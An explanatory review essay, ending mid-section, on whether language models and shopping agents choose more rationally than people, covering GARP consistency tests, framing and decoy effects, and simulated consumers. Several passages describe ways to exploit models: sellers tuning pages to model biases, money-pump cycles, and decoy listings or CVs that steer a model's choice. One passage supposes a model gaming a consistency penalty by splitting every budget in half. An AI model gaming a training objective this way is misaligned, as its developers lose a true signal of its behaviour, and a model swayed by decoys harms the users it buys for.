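# Do large language models make more rational consumer choices than people?

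## What would it mean for a shopper to choose rationally?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then tunes it to answer questions and follow instructions. A shopping agent is a language model with tools that let it open web pages, compare products, fill a cart and pay. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes several such systems that shoppers can already use. Amazon's Rufus answers questions about products and suggests alternatives, ChatGPT's shopping research writes buying guides, and Meta's Muse can make a purchase once the user approves it. Amazon's Buy for Me places orders with outside merchants and covers tens of millions of products.

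The use of AI for shopping is small but growing fast. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, that only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction, and that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (Adobe, 2026) reported that AI traffic to US retail sites was up 91% from a year earlier. For now, much of what researchers know about how models shop comes from experiments, which do not all give the model the same task.

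### Choosing, buying, recommending, imitating

In the simplest design, the model chooses without a stated user. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents two product pages in separate browser tabs and had them put one product in the cart. In the main experiments, the agent had no information about what anyone wanted, so it was free to decide what made one product better. Researchers can still test, for instance, whether the choice flips when the products swap places, but they usually cannot say which product was the right one.

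When a model buys for a user, the user's wishes count too. The main prompt in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) states that the user has delegated the purchase and wants it completed. It lists the possible steps, in order, as recommending a product, shortlisting it, adding it to the cart, checking out and purchasing, and it states that stopping at a recommendation leaves the task undone. A deployed product may also involve a third party, the operator, which is the company that runs the model and writes its standing instructions.

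When a language model only recommends products, the purchase also depends on how the person chooses among them. Guo, Xu and Zhang studied one consequence in a mathematical model of a market with three products of high, middling and low quality. Their AI assistant knows what each consumer values and always shortlists the two best products for that consumer. But consumers give too much weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out in the pair they see. Suppose a consumer used to see the high-quality product beside the low-quality one and bought the high-quality one. The assistant now shows the high-quality product beside the middling one. Because the difference in quality is smaller, the extra cost looks large for what it buys, and the consumer may switch to the middling product. The consumer then loses more in quality than they save in price, even though the assistant ranked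 every product correctly. Guo and colleagues derived this result from assumptions about attention and did not observe it in shoppers, but it is a good reason to measure recommendations and final purchases separately.

The remaining job is to imitate human shoppers, including their mistakes. A simulated consumer is a language model told to answer as a human shopper would, often so that a company can predict what people will buy. *TwinStore* (2026) puts simulated consumers into a visual store to narrow down the ideas a retailer will test with real customers. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) compares simulated consumers with real purchase records.

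A departure from perfect rationality counts against a model that chooses, buys or recommends, but can count in favour of a model that imitates people. For example, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, and told them that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% would make the trip. When the prices were swapped, 29% would, although the drive, the saving and the total bill were the same. A shopping agent that valued its user's time this inconsistently would be making a mistake, but a simulated consumer that gave the same answer in both cases would predict people's choices badly.

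### Five standards

"Rational" has several meanings in this literature. According to Tversky and Kahneman, expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rests on four substantive assumptions: cancellation, transitivity, dominance and invariance. Cancellation mostly concerns gambles, but the other three apply fairly directly to shopping, with transitivity as part of a broader requirement that choices be consistent. Two other criteria, search and fidelity to a user, come from outside expected utility theory.

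One standard of rational choice is consistency. A shopper who chooses oat milk over soy milk on Monday should not choose soy over oat on Tuesday if both are available at the same prices. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Revealed preference is the ranking of options implied by a shopper's purchases, regardless of what the shopper says. A related condition, the generalized axiom (GARP), extends the test to budgets and changing prices. These tests let experimenters check for contradictions without knowing what the shopper likes.

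The economist Amartya Sen thought that this appeal was misleading. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells his example of a guest who leaves the last apple on the table because taking it would be rude, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple and then an apple to nothing, but politeness explains both choices. The same pattern occurs in shops. Someone who buys the second-cheapest wine as a present, to avoid looking mean, will switch to the bottle that used to be cheapest if the shop adds a cheaper one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Consistency tests still have value, but the shopper's purpose has to be considered before an apparent contradiction is called an error.

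A rational shopper should never choose an option that another option dominates. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one attribute and no worse on any other. For example, if two sellers list the same kettle with the same warranty and delivery, one at $30 and the other at $35, the $30 listing dominates, and no preference about kettles justifies paying $35.

People are good at avoiding dominated options when they can see the dominance and bad at it when they cannot. Tversky and Kahneman asked each of 150 people to make two decisions about gambles at the same time. Of these people, 73% chose a pair of options that was $10 worse in every outcome than a pair chosen by 3%. When a separate group of 86 people saw the combined outcomes for each pair, all of them chose the better one. A delivery charge that appears only at checkout can similarly hide the fact that an offer is dominated.

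**Indifference to irrelevant presentation.** A shop charges $100 to customers who pay by card and $97 to those who pay cash. It can describe the $3 difference as a cash discount or a card surcharge. The prices are the same either way, so the description should not change how a shopper chooses to pay. According to Tversky and Kahneman, representatives of the credit-card industry asked for the word "discount". They had reason to, since consumers are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount. A product's place on a page is another example of presentation that can be irrelevant. A position effect is a change in a product's chance of being chosen that comes only from where or when it appears. It can be hard to decide which features of presentation are irrelevant. A "best seller" badge may carry some information about quality, so a shopper who favours the product with the badge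 is not clearly making a mistake, whereas randomly swapping the left and right products adds no information about quality.

A rational shopper weighs the effort of searching against the likely benefit. It makes little sense to drive to a fourth shop to save $2 on batteries, or to buy a $900 laptop from the first listing on the page. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) explains that when gathering information takes effort, how much to gather is part of the decision. In Simon's example, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an aspiration level, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. The right number of offers to wait for, or web pages to read, depends on how much effort looking takes and how much offers vary.

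One standard is **fidelity to the user's own preferences**. An agent fails it by buying a highly rated television that is poor for games for a user who plays them, though the purchase may meet every other standard. Visa (2026) built a benchmark for this problem and tested 22 models on 15 shopping challenges. The model has to find out what the customer needs through conversation, decline to buy if nothing fits, and uncover enough information to justify its decision, so that lucky guesses don't pass. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best.

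It is not always obvious what counts as the user's preference. Tversky and Kahneman distinguish "What do I want now?" from "What will I feel then?" and suggest that the second question, answered carefully, can be the more useful guide. An agent can therefore claim to be faithful whether it buys exactly what the user asked for or what the user will be glad to own.

### Passing one and failing another

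A perfect consistency score is evidence that a shopper follows some ranking, but not that the ranking is a good one. A shopper who always buys the brand whose name comes first in the alphabet makes consistent choices, because the alphabet ranks every brand. Page order, countdown timers and warm adjectives don't affect those choices. But the same shopper would buy a worse kettle from Acme even if a better one from Zenith were half the price.

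The standards can also conflict. Someone who reads listings from the top and buys the first decent kettle under $40 is following Simon's rule, which is a good one if reading is tiresome. If the order of the listings is reversed, the same person buys a different kettle, which is a position effect. Whether this is irrational depends on how much effort it would have taken to keep reading. A model that already has both product pages open needs almost no extra effort, so it doesn't have a hurried person's excuse.

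Fidelity to the user raises a different problem when the user's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose a user resents paying a surcharge but doesn't mind missing an equivalent discount. An agent must either copy this inconsistency or overrule the user to correct it. Tversky and Kahneman noted that the theory of coherent preferences requires people to resolve their inconsistencies "but offers no guidance on how to do so".

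### What is known of human shoppers

Traditional economics assumed that people have clear, extensive information, stable preferences and the skill to calculate their best option. In 1955, Simon replied that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. In his account, they consider some of the options, sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and stop when they find something good enough. This view became known as bounded rationality, a phrase that first appeared in Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International. Simplifying a choice in this way can be sensible. For example, Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, and that a good rule of thumb cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

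Tversky and Kahneman added that the shortfalls follow patterns. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Each further dollar also matters less as the sum grows, so $5 off $15 feels bigger than $5 off $125. The reference point can depend on how people categorize an expense. Of people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way to a play, 88% said they would still buy a $10 ticket, compared with 46% of those who imagined losing the ticket itself and having to buy another.

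Much of this evidence came from students answering short questionnaires in class, but the reversals persisted in the cases where researchers used real payoffs. Some evidence also comes from shops. If people worked equally hard to save each dollar, prices for the same item should vary between stores by about the same amount whether the item is cheap or expensive. Tversky and Kahneman cite data in which a product with twice the average price of another had 1.86 times the spread in prices. That fits with shoppers who hardly try harder to save $15 on a $150 purchase than $5 on a $50 one.

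Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein concluded that if presentation affects choices, whoever designs the form or the shelf can steer people. They called such steering a nudge, meaning a change in how options are presented that shifts choice without removing options or changing their prices. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials from academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US nudge units (teams that apply such methods in government). The average nudge in the journal trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the control group. In the 126 trials, the average was 1.4 points, or 8.0%. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points.

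The nudge-unit figure is the better guide to what a typical nudge does at scale, but those trials took place in government programmes, not shops, and a few nudges could work very well even though the average effect was 1.4 points. Cherep and colleagues had 30 people make 50 choices each between pairs of products. Nudges such as an expert's recommendation moved their choices by 9.9 points on average, far less than they moved many of the models. The effects of order (4 points), higher ratings (5) and lower price (9.4) were not statistically significant in this small sample. Presentation can still affect people strongly, as the 39-point gap in the calculator question shows, but these results suggest that the most famous demonstrations are a poor estimate of the everyday size of the effect.

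### Why models might do better, or worse

The limits Simon described apply to an organism with little time and a small working memory. A model does not get tired at the thirtieth listing, and it can add the delivery charge to every price before comparing any of them. This should help with dominance and presentation in particular. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) reports that people obey both rules when it is clear how they apply, and often break them otherwise. A shopper that puts every offer in the same form can see more easily how the rules apply. In their theory, Guo and colleagues assume, but do not show, that an agent with authority to select picks the best product for the consumer.

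Early evidence pointed the same way. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of economic rationality in which models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) mostly guessed, while GPT-4 did best. Models improved when they were asked to explain themselves or shown a few worked examples. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the link between capability and this kind of rationality may well have held.

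One reason for pessimism is that models learn from text written by people, a good deal of which is reviews, sales copy and advertising. A model can learn to favour products labelled "best seller" even if it has none of the mental limits that gave people the habit. Cherep and colleagues suspect that such habits come from the training data and from the reward signals developers later use to tune models. They also cite work in which step-by-step reasoning made models worse at tasks where deliberation makes people worse, so more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem.

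Models are also sensitive to the wording of instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that context shifts the strategic decisions of some models more than others. A shopping agent might therefore choose different kettles for two users who want the same one but ask for it in different words. *Seeing Like a Shopper* cites earlier research showing that language models prefer certain option labels in multiple-choice questions, favour the first answer when they judge pairs, and make more use of the beginning and end of a long text than of its middle. This last habit weakens the argument that models can easily compare many products, because a model can easily take in forty listings and still neglect the twentieth. Sellers have an incentive to learn such habits, and retailers already modify their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations.

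## Are models' budget choices more consistent than people's?

Economists have long used GARP to look for contradictions in people's purchases. Since 2023, language models have scored higher than people on this test, at least when researchers word the questions in the usual way.

### How the test works

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 pears. A week later the prices have swapped, and the same shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. In the first week the second basket would have cost $8, leaving $2 for more fruit. In the second week the first basket would also have cost $8, but the shopper didn't choose it. If the shopper prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

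A basket that a shopper buys is "directly revealed preferred" to every other basket the shopper could have afforded. Preferences can also be revealed through a chain, so someone who buys A when B is affordable, and B when C is affordable, has revealed a preference for A over C. A shopper violates GARP by revealing a preference for A over C, directly or through a chain, and also buying C when A was strictly cheaper. Checking every pair of purchases is enough to find a violation when there are only two goods, but with three or more, purchases can form a contradictory loop even if no two of them conflict.

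A utility function gives each basket a number, which is higher for baskets the shopper likes more. GARP matters because the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem in 1967 that purchases satisfy it if and only if some utility function gives every purchase the highest number among the baskets the shopper could afford. This function can always be chosen so that it rises with more of any good and is concave, which roughly means that each extra pear adds no more than the one before.

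*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the inequalities that determine whether such a function exists. Each purchase gets a utility, u, and a positive number, λ, which acts as the value of one more dollar at that purchase. For every pair of purchases, the gain in utility from switching to the other basket must be no more than λ times the extra money the other basket would have cost. In the fruit example, switching would have saved $2 each time, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

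GARP is pass or fail, so a one-cent slip counts the same as a gross contradiction. The efficiency index (CCEI) measures how large the contradictions are. The calculation multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before checking what else the shopper could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the fruit example, each budget is $10 and each rejected basket costs $8. If e is above 0.8, both rejected baskets still cost less than the reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly $8 and neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8.

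Economists often read this as waste, meaning that the shopper could have done as well with 20% less money. Andrews cites a critique of such readings and also points out a technical flaw in the index, which can equal 1 even when GARP fails if a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. Drawing prices at random makes that coincidence practically impossible, provided the shopper spends everything and treats each budget separately.

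### GPT-3.5 against people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods, and the amount that a point bought varied from task to task. The researchers used four kinds of goods:

- **Risk:** two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out.
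- **Time:** money today and money in a month.
- **Social:** money for the decision maker and money for a stranger.
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes.

A run consisted of 25 budgets with random prices. The researchers did 100 runs in each domain, or 10,000 choices in all.

They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned them to the original wording or one of two variations, with more than 110 people in each group. Each participant made 100 decisions across all four domains. The median participant took 30.5 minutes, or less than 20 seconds per decision. Participants received $6, and one in 30 received a bonus that could depend on their choices, though the food choices were hypothetical.

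The table shows the average efficiency index that Chen and colleagues found.

| Domain | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, menu of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every domain. The averages are close because people's contradictions were mostly small, but the gap is wider in how often there were no contradictions. Depending on the domain, 81% to 95% of GPT-3.5's runs had none, compared with about 43% to 79% of people. GPT-3.5 also responded more reliably to prices. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative quantity bought was between −0.95 and −0.99 for GPT-3.5 and between −0.67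 and −0.83 for people, where −1 means that a higher relative price always went with a smaller relative quantity.

The two variations kept the budgets essentially the same but changed how they were presented. The first reversed the price wording, so that a prompt that had said one point buys 0.8 kg of meat would now say that 1.25 points buy 1 kg. GPT's scores fell in all four domains, and in the social domain 88% of runs scored below 0.9. The correlation between price and quantity almost vanished for risk (−0.05) and time (−0.12). For social choices it became positive (0.27), meaning the model tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive. In the second variation, the model picked from 11 options along the budget line instead of stating its own split, and its scores also fell.

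People also became less consistent under both changes, significantly so for risk and time, but their scores fell by less than GPT's. This matters for shopping because GPT-3.5 beat people in the format least like a shop and did badly with the wordings that shops use. A label gives the price of a kilogram of tomatoes, and hardly ever how many kilograms a dollar buys. Shops also sell fixed items from a list.

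Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" when the prices looked unfamiliar and "all or nothing" when it saw a list. The model would have passed GARP if it had applied either habit every time, because splitting the points evenly and always taking the first option are both consistent rules. The low scores mean the model did not stick to any one rule.

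### What a high score is worth

Someone who always spends half the budget on each good gets a perfect score without comparing the goods. They also pass the price check with a correlation of −1, because half the budget buys fewer tomatoes when tomatoes cost more. So neither result shows that GPT-3.5 was comparing the goods.

The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from the choices show more clearly what the model was doing. They fitted two numbers in each domain, α and ρ. α is the weight on one of the two goods (in the risk domain, on the better outcome), with 0.5 meaning equal weight. ρ measures how readily the chooser shifts spending towards the good with the lower price. At 0, each good's share of the budget stays the same whatever the prices, and at 1, the whole budget goes on the good with the lower price. For people, α ranged from 0.51 for time to 0.74 for social choices,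 where it is the weight on their own money, and ρ ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. For GPT, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52.

Those numbers fit a simple rule, which is to divide the points in proportion to their returns. In the researchers' formula, the share of the budget that goes to good 1 is g / ((p₁/p₂)^r + g), where r = ρ/(1 − ρ) and g = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ)). If α and ρ are both one half, then r and g are both 1 and the share is p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which matches the rule. For example, if a point earns $0.80 on one side and $0.20 on the other, 80 points go to the first and 20 to the second. GPT gave that answer to a practice question about sharing money with a stranger at those returns. The estimates are averages, so they don't prove that GPT followed the rule. But it treated a stranger's income, next month's money and tomatoes almost identically,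 so its choices probably depended little on what it was dividing the points between.

How a model reaches its choices arguably doesn't matter. Revealed preference theory makes no claim about how a shopper decides, and a simple rule applied reliably has advantages. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a seller can trade it around this cycle and take money from its user each time, which can't happen to an agent whose choices are consistent.

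However, GPT's way of splitting the points could be wasteful. In another practice question, each point earned $0.80 today or $0.20 in a month. GPT put 75 points on today and 25 on next month, for $60 now and $5 later. Putting all 100 points on today would have paid $80 immediately, and anyone who wanted money next month could have saved $20 of that, leaving $60 now and $20 later. People's ρ for time was 0.98, meaning they put nearly everything on whichever date paid more. When choosing between dates, people were therefore slightly less consistent than GPT but made better use of the money.

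**Could the test have caught errors?** With only two budgets, it would have missed most of them. A shopper who picked a random point on each budget in the fruit example would contradict themselves only one time in nine. But 25 budgets contain 300 pairs. When Chen and colleagues simulated shoppers who chose at random on their budgets, 99.9% violated GARP, and the average index was about 0.72. This is good evidence that not just anyone would pass, but it only rules out choices that are close to random.

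In another, less reassuring check, they built artificial choosers by mixing choices from different runs or different people. In every domain, at least 95% of the mixtures made from people's choices violated GARP, compared with between 8% and 26% of those made from GPT's. Chen and colleagues explain that such mixtures rarely fail when everyone has the same preferences. This implies that the experiment compared more than 110 different people with 100 runs that were close to a single shopper facing many sets of prices. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites this similarity as early evidence that demand could become more uniform if agents do everyone's shopping.

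Andrews argues that GARP may be a stronger test in settings with more than two goods and 25 budgets, since a model can answer far more questions than a person. But adding goods without adding budgets would make the test weaker. In a two-budget example from Crawford and Tian's *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods, and 95% do with three. They prove that for a fixed number of budgets, under mild conditions on prices, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. Choices can violate GARP only if spending strongly favours particular goods, and most ways of dividing money among many goods don't favour them enough.

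A richer test therefore needs many more budgets as well as more goods. One experiment with people used three goods and 50 budgets. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports that only 20 of the 154 participants satisfied GARP, and that the average index was 0.870. A language model's score on the same budgets would be more informative than another near-perfect score on two goods.

A consistency score doesn't measure whether a model's choices suit the person it is choosing for. An agent that split a vegetarian's budget between ham and tomatoes by a fixed rule would get a perfect consistency score of 1. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find solutions "that you like most" and mentioned no user. Adding that the decision maker was old, young, female or college-educated changed neither the model's scores nor its estimated preferences, although both vary between groups of real people.

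There is also some evidence that models are less consistent when they work from someone else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a person's account of what they like, then answers questions about single items and about pairs of offers. If the answers reflected one stable set of preferences, there would be a set of dollar values for the items that fit every answer. No set of values fit the models' answers.

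### Later models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks on four models newer than GPT-3.5, two large (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) and two small (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Two of its researchers had also worked on the 2023 study. The large models scored between 0.994 and 1.000, higher than the 2023 human participants in both domains. Qwen scored higher than the participants only on social choices, and Llama scored 0.953 on risk, which was lower than the participants' score.

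The large models also scored at least 0.994 when they had to pick from a menu of 21 options. The small models' scores still dropped. On risk, Llama fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen from 0.980 to 0.902. Putting all 25 questions into a single prompt lowered their scores more, with Qwen's risk score dropping to 0.739 and Llama's social score to 0.756, not far above random choice. The large models' scores hardly changed. The menu problem seems to have gone away as models improved. Wang and colleagues don't report testing the reversed price wording, so their results don't show whether that problem went away too.

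They also gave the models personas, including a range of occupations, and found no significant effect on consistency in any of the four. That conflicts with the results in Wen's *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (2025). Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist, and reports an average index of 0.127 for the biotechnologist and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 for a basic agent without a specialism. Andrews cites this as evidence that expert roles substantially reduce compliance with GARP.

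Wen's figures are hard to believe. The basic agent had 99 GARP violations, against 88 for the biotechnologist and 100 for the economist, so the supposed harm appears only in the index. Wen also lists GPT's index from the 2023 study as 0.873, but Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 in every domain. And the experts' scores are far below the roughly 0.72 that random choice produces. If Wen used the same range of prices as the 2023 study, no shopper could score below 0.1, and an average of 0.127 would require choices that were almost as contradictory as possible. A mistake in reading the answers or computing the index seems more likely than an economist persona that chooses much less consistently than chance. Until someone reproduces the effect, the null result from Wang and colleagues is the better guide.

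Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in 2026 with a different method. Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and riskiness, and had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), so it could not reason first. The models almost never chose an investment that was worse on both counts, and their rankings were almost never circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). But moving an option within the menu or adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model favoured an option. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so the choice itself changed only when the model was nearly indifferent. All twelve models were averse to risk, but the degree differed between developers, so two users who gave the same instruction to different companies' models could end up with quite different investments.

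The ban on reasoning may have made these models look worse than they would in normal use. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory in language models, but substantially fewer when the models used more reasoning.

Consistency about money may not carry over to other subjects. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the budget test to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 combinations of answers, and the available combinations changed as a budget does when prices change. Seror compared each model's index with those of simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus.

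Only seven of 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random choosers, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. The seven included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but also the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, so capability doesn't explain which models passed. Failures are hard to interpret because, as Seror warns, the menus may have left out a consistent model's preferred answer and forced it into inconsistent choices. Passing isn't impressive either, since most models' estimated ideal answers were close to the middle of the scale, and always leaning towards the middle is a simple rule, much like splitting the points.

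### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using these tests in training as well as evaluation. A developer could have a model divide thousands of made-up budgets, then penalize it by 1 minus its efficiency index. Nobody would have to label the right answers. Because GARP captures everything that utility maximization implies for budget choices, a model that satisfies it cannot fail any other test of utility maximization on the same data. Andrews suggests keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions, since different characters may reasonably have different preferences.

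A model trained with this penalty could learn to split every budget in half, which would bring the penalty to zero without teaching it anything about shopping. Andrews accepts that a coherent model's goals "could be terrible" and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that the penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it. They also cite earlier research in which the efficiency index was highly sensitive to how the experimenter set up the test.

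Their alternative is to train on examples of consistent behaviour. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers whose purchases all satisfied GARP and used them to tune Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts sequences of numbers. They then showed it the first 35 choices of each of the 154 people in the three-good experiment and had it predict later ones. Training on the artificial consumers cut the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15. The training helped even though the artificial consumers were perfectly consistent and most of the real people were not. But Chronos-2 is not a language model and doesn't choose anything, so the result is stronger evidence that this training helps predict shoppers than that it would help a model make better choices.

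Buchanan and Foster came closer to what a shopping agent would need. They tuned an open-source language model towards several preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. This avoids the problem of a consistent but arbitrary rule, because the developer chooses the model's preferences. The developer must then find out how much risk the user wants to take.

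## Do extra options, defaults and wording change models' choices as they change people's?

GARP tests vary prices and budgets. Psychologists who study consumers more often keep the products and prices fixed, change something that should make no difference, and see whether people choose differently. Researchers have run many of these experiments on language models. Early models often showed the same biases as people, though closer comparisons sometimes find an effect in models but not in people, or the reverse.

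### A third option that nobody wants

Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs $40 and has a quality rating of 60, while pair B costs $80 and has a rating of 80. Half the customers buy A and half buy B. The shop then adds pair C, which costs $90 and has a rating of 75. C is worse than B on both price and quality. Hardly anyone buys it, but B's share rises from 50% to 65%.

This violates a condition called regularity, under which adding an option cannot raise an existing option's share. A customer with a settled ranking of headphones will either buy the same pair as before or switch to C, so B can lose customers but can't gain any. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that regularity also holds in random utility models, where a customer's tastes can vary from day to day but don't depend on what is on the shelf.

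The decoy effect, also known as the attraction effect, is a rise in one option's share after a shop adds a third option that is inferior to that option. In the example, B is the target, A is the competitor and C is the decoy.

A simple way of comparing products can produce this effect. Each product gets a point for every rival it beats on price and another for every rival it beats on quality. With only A and B on sale, they tie at one point each. Adding C makes B win by 3 points to 2, although A and B haven't changed. B beats both rivals on quality and C on price, while A beats both rivals on price but neither on quality.

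The shop could instead add pair D, which costs $160 and has a rating of 95. B is now in the middle on both price and quality, and a rise in its share for that reason is called a compromise effect. Counting points doesn't produce this effect, because all three pairs score 2. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a rule based on ranks can generate the decoy effect but not the compromise effect, so a chooser could show one without the other.

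Neither effect is always a mistake, because a shopper can learn something from the options on offer, as Sen's wine buyer does. Someone who has no idea what headphones should cost might reasonably take C as a sign that $80 is a fair price for B. That justification is weaker when the experimenter supplies all the relevant numbers and says how much each one matters.

### Decoys in early models

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such biases come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties described by price and quality, with and without a decoy. The bias score was the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it.

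Tuning had mixed effects on the decoy scores. When the target was the more expensive option, tuning raised the score of the open model Mistral-7B from 0.03 to 0.24 but lowered that of Google's T5 from 0.02 to −0.18. When the target was the cheaper option, tuning raised T5's score from −0.15 to 0.20 and hardly changed Mistral's. GPT-4, available for testing only in its tuned form, scored 0.38 with expensive targets and 0.05 with cheap ones.

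Their evidence on the certainty effect was more consistent. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both chances are multiplied by four, they prefer the certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Multiplying both chances by the same number shouldn't flip the preference. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on this bias, and two tuned successors scored 0.24 and 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning.

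Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies biases. That may be right, but the untuned GPT-3 almost always chose the last option in the decoy test, whatever the products were. A decoy can't sway a model that ignores the products, so part of the increase in bias may have come from tuned models starting to take the products into account.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, isolated the decoy effect better by testing hiring instead of shopping, so their prompts had no brands or prices. In one prompt, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had to hire a nurse. The first candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the second had six and three. The prompt stated that the two skills were equally important. A third candidate, the decoy, had two and five, which was worse than the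 first candidate on both skills but better than the second on patient care.

Adding the decoy raised the target's chance of selection for all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The average effect was larger with GPT-4. The researchers averaged over every order of the candidates, so position can't explain the result. Candidates who were worse than both of the others had little influence, which suggests the models responded to the dominance relation and not just to a longer list. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov note that an applicant could exploit this by sending a second, worse CV under another name. A seller could do the same with a second, worse listing.

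More recent studies found weaker effects. The inferior third option in Buchanan and Foster's investment tests usually left a model's ranking unchanged. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial model called Jev that gives each option a probability instead of writing an answer. Its main tasks were to infer users' intentions from their messages. Adding an option that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, shifting the odds about 10% in favour of the right one. This is the opposite of a decoy effect and is consistent with regularity. But the options had no attributes such as price or quality, so the added ones resembled the wrong answer without being clearly worse.

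The same researchers tried to reduce the effect of irrelevant options by having Jev answer a separate yes/no question about each option, a method a shopping agent could copy. This made Jev's scores almost independent of what else was on the list, but it picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than when it compared the options side by side.

### People and their digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the same tests on people and on models imitating those people. Each "digital twin" was GPT-4.1 with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to answer as that person while allowing for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

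For the decoy and compromise tests, 501 people and their 501 twins each made three hypothetical choices among printers, televisions and phone plans. One choice had two options, another included a decoy, and the third included an extreme option that made the target a compromise. The researchers wrote new product descriptions so that GPT-4.1 could not have seen them in training.

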